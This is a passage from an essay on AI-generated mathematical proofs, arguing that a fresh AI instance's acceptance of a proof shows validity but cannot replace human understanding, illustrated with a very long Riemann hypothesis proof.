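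Testimony also can't replace understanding. *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* distinguishes two uses of a proof, to convince people that a claim is valid and to help them understand why. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) likewise separate a proof's formal correctness from its value for mathematical knowledge. An acceptance is evidence only of validity. That may be enough for someone who needs a technical lemma, but not for someone who wants to learn why the primes behave as they do. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

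After a fresh instance accepts a short informal proof, a person can still read the proof, learn why the theorem holds, and stop relying on the instance's verdict. This is hardly possible for the Riemann proof, whose written version would run to about 60,000 pages.
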